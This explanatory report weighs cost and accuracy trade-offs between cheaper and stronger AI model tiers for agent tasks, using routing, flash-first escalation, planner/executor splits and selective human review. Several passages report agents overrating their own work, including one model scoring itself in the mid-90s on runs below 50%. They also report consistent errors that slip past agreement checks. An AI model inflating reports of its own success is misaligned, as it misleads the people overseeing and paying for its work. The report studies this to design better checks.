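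The last arrangement, called routing, is the cheapest if it sorts every task correctly. But each complex task that goes to the flash model unchecked costs an extra $34.40, and each simple task that goes to the pro model with a check costs an extra $8.86. If the router sends a tenth of each kind to the wrong model, the average cost rises to $7.40, only 20 cents less than using the pro model for everything without checks.

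Predicting which model a request needs is difficult. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods that choose a model from the request alone. On five benchmarks, even the best versions scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if one exists. The top five methods were only 0.22 points apart on average. More training data, larger encoders and fine-tuning together added 1.24 points. The researchers think routers mostly learn which models are better in general, not which one will fail on a particular request. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) also found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

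The hotel's problem is easier because it can count the linked stays in a request and send any request with three or more to the pro model. It has already measured both tiers on tasks of that kind, so it doesn't have to predict the result of each one.

For other tasks, the request may not reveal how hard the job is. A software fault may be a typing error or may require changes throughout a program. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets a cheap model work for three turns, then uses a small trained model to predict from those turns whether it will succeed. If it predicts failure, a more expensive model starts from the beginning. The method is scored on a scale where 0 is no better than mixing the two models at random, and 1 is the expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, it scored 0.78, compared with about 0.63 for a version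 that saw only the task description.

### Flash first, then pro

A buyer can also give every task to the flash model first and pass on to the pro model only those whose results fail a test. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, using two sizes of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash and the much larger GLM-4.7. The tasks were 500 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, which includes estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need to fix each one.

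| Estimated time for an engineer | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.7 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 36% | 68% | 32 |
| Over 1 hour | 2% | 36% | 34 |

The researchers used these runs to calculate what would have happened if the flash model had tried each task first, for up to two hours, and GLM-4.7 had started from scratch whenever the flash model failed. The calculation covered the 466 tasks with complete records for both models.

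| Arrangement | Tasks solved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 only | 71.2% | 2,585 |
| Flash first, then GLM-4.7 | 73.4% | 2,160 |
| Hard tasks straight to GLM-4.7, flash first on the rest | 73.4% | 2,122 |

Trying the flash model first cut the computing cost by 16.4%. Knowing every task's difficulty in advance would have raised the saving only to 17.9%, so a buyer with a good test of the model's output may not need a router to choose a model for each task. The average time per task roughly doubled, from 41.6 minutes to 84.5, so this approach would suit overnight work better than work where someone is waiting for a reply.

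The success rate couldn't have fallen in this simulation, because a task counted as solved if either model's recorded run passed. The extra 2.2 points come from tasks that only the flash model solved, and some of those successes may be luck, since each model tried each task once. A bigger limitation for a buyer is that the simulation used the benchmark's own tests to decide when to escalate. Those tests define the correct result, and a buyer with a new bug doesn't have them.

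A small model can also cost more than a large one if it keeps working for a long time without succeeding. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) found many tasks where this happened.

### Escalation needs a way to detect failure

The hotel's invented values show how much depends on the test. Suppose an automatic test is free and never rejects correct work. The pro model solves every complex task that the flash model solves and half of the rest, so the success rates are still 70% for flash and 85% for pro. If the pro model's result also fails the test, staff repair it for $30.

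| Share of failures the test catches | Flash first, then pro | Pro only, with the same test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.90 | $5.50 |
| 90% | $12.72 | $8.05 |
| 60% | $33.10 | $15.70 |

Starting with the flash model saves 60 cents a task if the test is perfect, but costs $17.40 more a task if the test catches only 60% of failures. To break even, the test must catch about 99% of failures, because escalation corrects only the failures the test catches and the flash model fails twice as often as the pro model.

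Zellinger and Thomson found a similar effect with real models on difficult maths questions, where the smaller model judged its own answers and passed the doubtful ones to the large model. If waiting time didn't matter, sending everything to the large model was generally better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was a combination that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which was unusually good at recognising its own errors. That combination beat the large model alone in most scenarios, even when a mistake cost as much as $10,000. Llama also graded the answers in the study, which may have made its self-assessment look better than it was, though the researchers expect this effect to be small.

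Most agents judge their own work poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to review solutions to 100 hard programming tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct. The reviewer used the same model as the agent that wrote the solution.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
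| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were too high, and a buyer could not correct for that just by escalating anything below 90%, because they also barely separated good solutions from bad ones. Given one good and one bad solution, GPT's estimate was higher for the good one 58% of the time, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. It may also have helped Claude and Gemini tell good solutions from bad ones, but GPT lowered all its estimates by about the same amount.

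Newer models also overrate their own work. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did so by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that actually scored below 50%.

The business software used in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) returned error messages for badly formed requests but not for breaches of company policy. An escalation test for booking changes should therefore recalculate the charge from the policy, using code that the agent didn't write.

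Letting an agent retry until it passes a weak test can let more wrong results through. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that allowing more attempts before a person steps in can increase the share of work the AI finishes alone, but doesn't guarantee better results. Suppose an agent always gets a certain task wrong, and the test misses each wrong result 40% of the time, independently. With three attempts, the chance that a wrong result gets through is 78%.

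### When repeated runs agree on a mistake

A buyer without a test might run the flash model three times and escalate only when the answers differ. This catches occasional errors but misses recurring ones. If the agent leaves out the late-change fee every time, all three runs will return €60.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. Larger models made about as many of these consistent errors as smaller ones, though far fewer inconsistent ones. Detectors based on agreement between samples did roughly as badly as guessing on the consistent errors. Reasoning before answering may make errors more consistent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on in two Qwen3 models, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same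 question became more likely to match. The models also made fewer errors overall, so this isn't a reason to switch reasoning off.

Agreement between repeated runs is more useful for deciding which answers to accept than for improving them. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, taking the majority answer from three runs of a question-answering agent raised accuracy by at most two points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed gave 87% to 88% accuracy for three of the four models, on between 54% and 62% of the questions. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy was 73%, hardly better than a single run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate model in the study, but 61% of its errors were consistent across runs.

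A model from another company gives a better second opinion than another run of the same model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

### Pro plans, flash executes

The tiers can also share a single task. The pro model plans the work, and the flash model carries out the many cheaper steps. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested how much a good plan helps by giving the same small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, plans from different sources and having it try to fix the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified.

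| Source of the plan | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The small model itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% to 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

A plan from Sonnet added 15 points, almost three times as much as the small model's own plan. Sonnet's small lead over Opus could be chance, but it gives a buyer a reason to try the mid-priced model as planner. The plans may not have been cheap, because the planner could take up to 500 turns to explore the code, while the small model had 100 turns to make the repair.

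*PEAR* (2025) also found that the planner matters more than the executor. The system scored about 30% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner and a flash model as executor, and about 50% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor.

There is less evidence on cost. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), three set-ups played 15 games of the board game Risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro planning for Gemini 3 Flash won eight games at a total cost of $2.80. Pro alone won four and cost $6.28, and Flash alone won three and cost $2.08. The mixed set-up was clearly cheaper than Pro alone, but its lead in wins could be chance, since it would win at least eight games about 9% of the time if all three were equally good.

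Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reverses the roles, so the smaller model runs the task and calls Opus for advice when it gets stuck. With advice, Haiku's score on a web research test rose from 19.7% to 41.2%. Sonnet gained 2.7 points on a coding test and cost 11.9% less per task, but it ran with thinking off when it had the advisor and on when it worked alone, which may explain some of the saving. Anthropic sells this feature and reported these figures itself. Like escalation, the method depends on the smaller model detecting that it needs help, so a fee it had overlooked would not trigger a call to Opus.

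### Choosing which results to check

Staff can save time by checking only the results most likely to be wrong, if they have a way to identify those results. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured this on six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting the terms of a fund. Review began with the items the model was least confident about, and the goal was to let through errors in no more than 1% of items.

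| What the model provides | Share a person must review | Set-ups that met the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| The answer, its source and a stated confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, after the model rechecks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Asking for sources and confidence roughly halved the review work. Adding a self-check brought little further benefit and raised the total time to 2.3 times that of the plain version. Similarly, general requests to verify did nothing for Terra. A mid-tier model was 96.9% accurate and the frontier model 95.9%, so paying for the larger model would have gained nothing on this work.

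Stated confidence isn't always informative. It was close to useless in Ahuja's summaries of real filings and for most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline bookings. Before the hotel skips checks because the agent says it is confident, it should confirm on its own test tasks that the agent states lower confidence when it is wrong.

Even work that doesn't justify routine checks needs occasional ones, because otherwise the hotel won't notice if the success rate falls after a change to the model, the tools or the policy. Checking one in 50 simple requests at random would add $0.20 to the average cost of a simple request.
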